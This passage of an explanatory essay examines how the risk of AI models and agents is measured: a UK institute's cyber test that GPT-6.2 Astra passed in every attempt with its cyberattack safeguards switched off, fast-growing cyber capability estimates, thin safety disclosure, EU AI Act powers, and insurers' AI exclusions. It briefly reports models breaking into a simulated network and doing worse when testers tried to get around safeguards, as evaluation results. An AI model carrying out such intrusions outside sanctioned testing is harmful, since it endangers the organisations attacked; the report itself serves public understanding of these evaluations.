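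*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all twelve of its attempts when the institute tested it from 10 to 13 November. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. Anyone who had judged OpenAI's models by Sol's results would have badly underestimated the next generation.

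Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence of how the model performs under the test's conditions. It rules out a true success rate below about 78%, with 95% confidence (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But the test conditions differed from ordinary use. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the researchers had disabled the safeguards against cyberattacks, so the results don't reflect how the public version behaves. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, adds that a setup error gave both models more access at the start than the researchers had intended. A real attacker would also have to get past any security team that was watching.

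The institute's estimates of the speed of progress have held up almost as poorly. It measures the length of cybersecurity task that models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which means growing by a factor of 2.8 in a year. In February 2026 it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 in a year. Newer models have exceeded that estimate too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

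This affects people who will never use GPT-6.2 Astra, because attackers may get models of similar ability. An email agent that passed a security test in spring could be easier to attack by winter, even if its maker hasn't changed it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations to consider any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier outdated, Engadget reports. By contrast, a lift and the people who use it change little in the six months after an examination.

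Old results can also make a bot look worse than it is. Someone who relied on States United's autumn 2025 figures would have expected ChatGPT to make errors it had stopped making by the winter. A rating is therefore hard to use without a date and version name.

### Disclosure and the EU's new powers

Independent testers would have an easier job if companies published more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. Stanford HAI reports that the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition used new indicators and included some companies for the first time, so the fall probably exaggerates how much more secretive companies became. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing resources and what happens after release. The last of these would be the most useful to someone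 who wants to know how often a bot does harm.

Companies also publish few safety results that customers could compare. Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven leading models had reported results on nine common tests of ability and nine tests of safety and responsibility. They had reported 36 of the 63 possible results for ability but only 5 of the 63 for safety and responsibility. The companies do run their own safety tests, but each tests in its own way. Customers can therefore compare how well two bots do mathematics, but they can't compare how well the bots resist harmful requests.

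Even a shared safety test has to cover the right conditions. On the AILuminate test, several models received "good" or "very good" ratings in ordinary use, but every model did worse when testers deliberately tried to get around the safeguards.

In Europe, companies no longer fully control what outsiders can examine. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. The Commission can request access to a model through a developer interface or to its source code. If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model.

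The European Commission's powers over AI models under the AI Act make AI companies accountable somewhat as drug companies are, but the Commission doesn't have to approve each model before its release. Its findings may not reach users, because the Act protects trade secrets. These powers also cover only models, while much of an agent's risk comes from what the surrounding software lets the model do. The Commission's work may therefore make European users safer without leaving them better informed about a particular bot.

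### How insurers price a risk

Insurers have a stronger motive than most raters to estimate risk accurately, because they lose money if they underestimate it. Suppose 10,000 shops buy the same policy, and in a typical year 200 of them claim an average of £5,000 each. The claims come to £1 million, or £100 per shop, so the insurer charges each shop £100 plus something for costs and profit. That price will cover the claims as long as next year is roughly like previous years.

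Insurers have few past years of data on AI agents. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* explains that losses from AI are hard to price because there is relatively little claims data on them. In October 2026, John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some of the missing data may be recorded under other categories, because until recently most policies covered losses from AI without mentioning it. For example, an insurer may have recorded a chatbot's mistake as an ordinary professional error.

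A short claims record leaves a wide range of possible premiums. If 300 firms use an agent for a year and none makes a claim, the true claim rate could still be as high as 1% a year, by the rule of three. If a claim would cost £100,000, the fair premium before the insurer's expenses could be anything from almost nothing to £1,000.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their coverage. In January 2026, new standard exclusions became available for the general liability policies that American businesses buy to cover injuries and damage to other people. According to the National Law Review, form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. The narrower CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 is for policies that cover a firm's products and completed work.

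Insurers can choose whether to add these forms. Where they do, the phrase "arising out of" can exclude many claims, because the AI doesn't have to be the only cause of the harm. One insurer, Berkley, has added a broader "absolute" exclusion to some of its specialist policies, and it may apply to any claim involving the use of AI. A customer injured by a shop's bad AI advice might then have to seek compensation from the shop itself, which may be unable to pay.

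Reuters found that most cyber insurers were clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of adding exclusions. A few companies sell policies specifically for AI mistakes. One of them, Armilla, tests a model for weaknesses before covering it and checks how the customer manages risk, according to Newsmax. It won't cover applications that focus on mental health or anything related to medical diagnosis.

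### What a refusal to insure means

An insurer has money at stake, so its refusal to cover a use of AI is sometimes an expert's warning. But an insurer that turned down every new use of AI for lack of data would refuse the safe ones as readily as the dangerous ones, so its refusal would not be evidence of danger (a likelihood ratio of 1).

If missing data is the main reason, insurers should be willing to accept small amounts of risk while they gather claims data. Many are doing this. The National Law Review reports that some offer separate AI cover and others set a lower cap on payouts for losses from AI. Insurers did much the same with cyberattacks when those were new.

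Losses that happen together can bankrupt an insurer even if it knows the average number of claims exactly. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and will almost certainly receive fewer than 150. Now suppose all the firms' agents run on one model, and a single fault in that model would affect every firm at once. The average is still 100 claims a year, but they all come in about one year in 100, when there are 10,000. An insurer with only enough money to pay 150 claims would go bankrupt that year.

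According to Reuters, insurers are discussing exclusions for this kind of event, in which one model or platform causes losses at many organisations. They have reason to worry, since nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied depend on three families of models. A single firm can learn little about its own risk from such an exclusion, because that risk is 1% in both cases. The exclusion is more of a warning for governments, which may have to deal with the year of 10,000 claims.

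Armilla's refusals are harder to explain in either of these ways. It covers other new uses of AI that also have short records, so a general lack of data can't be the whole reason it turns down medical diagnosis and mental health. The reason may be severity. Even if deaths are very rare, one death could lead to a far larger claim than an agent that orders too much stock. Another possible reason is that a test before the policy starts can't reveal how a bot will affect a suicidal user. Armilla's refusals are some evidence that these uses are riskier than most, but not that harm is common.

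Doyle argued that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty". He may be right, but as a broker he earns money when insurers offer cover.

The availability of insurance doesn't show that a bot is safe, because an insurer can cover a dangerous bot if the premium is high enough and the maximum payout low enough. Insurers also count only losses that somebody can claim for. If a companion bot gradually replaces a fifteen-year-old's friends, her parents will probably have nothing to claim for, and the harm won't appear in an insurer's figures however common it becomes.
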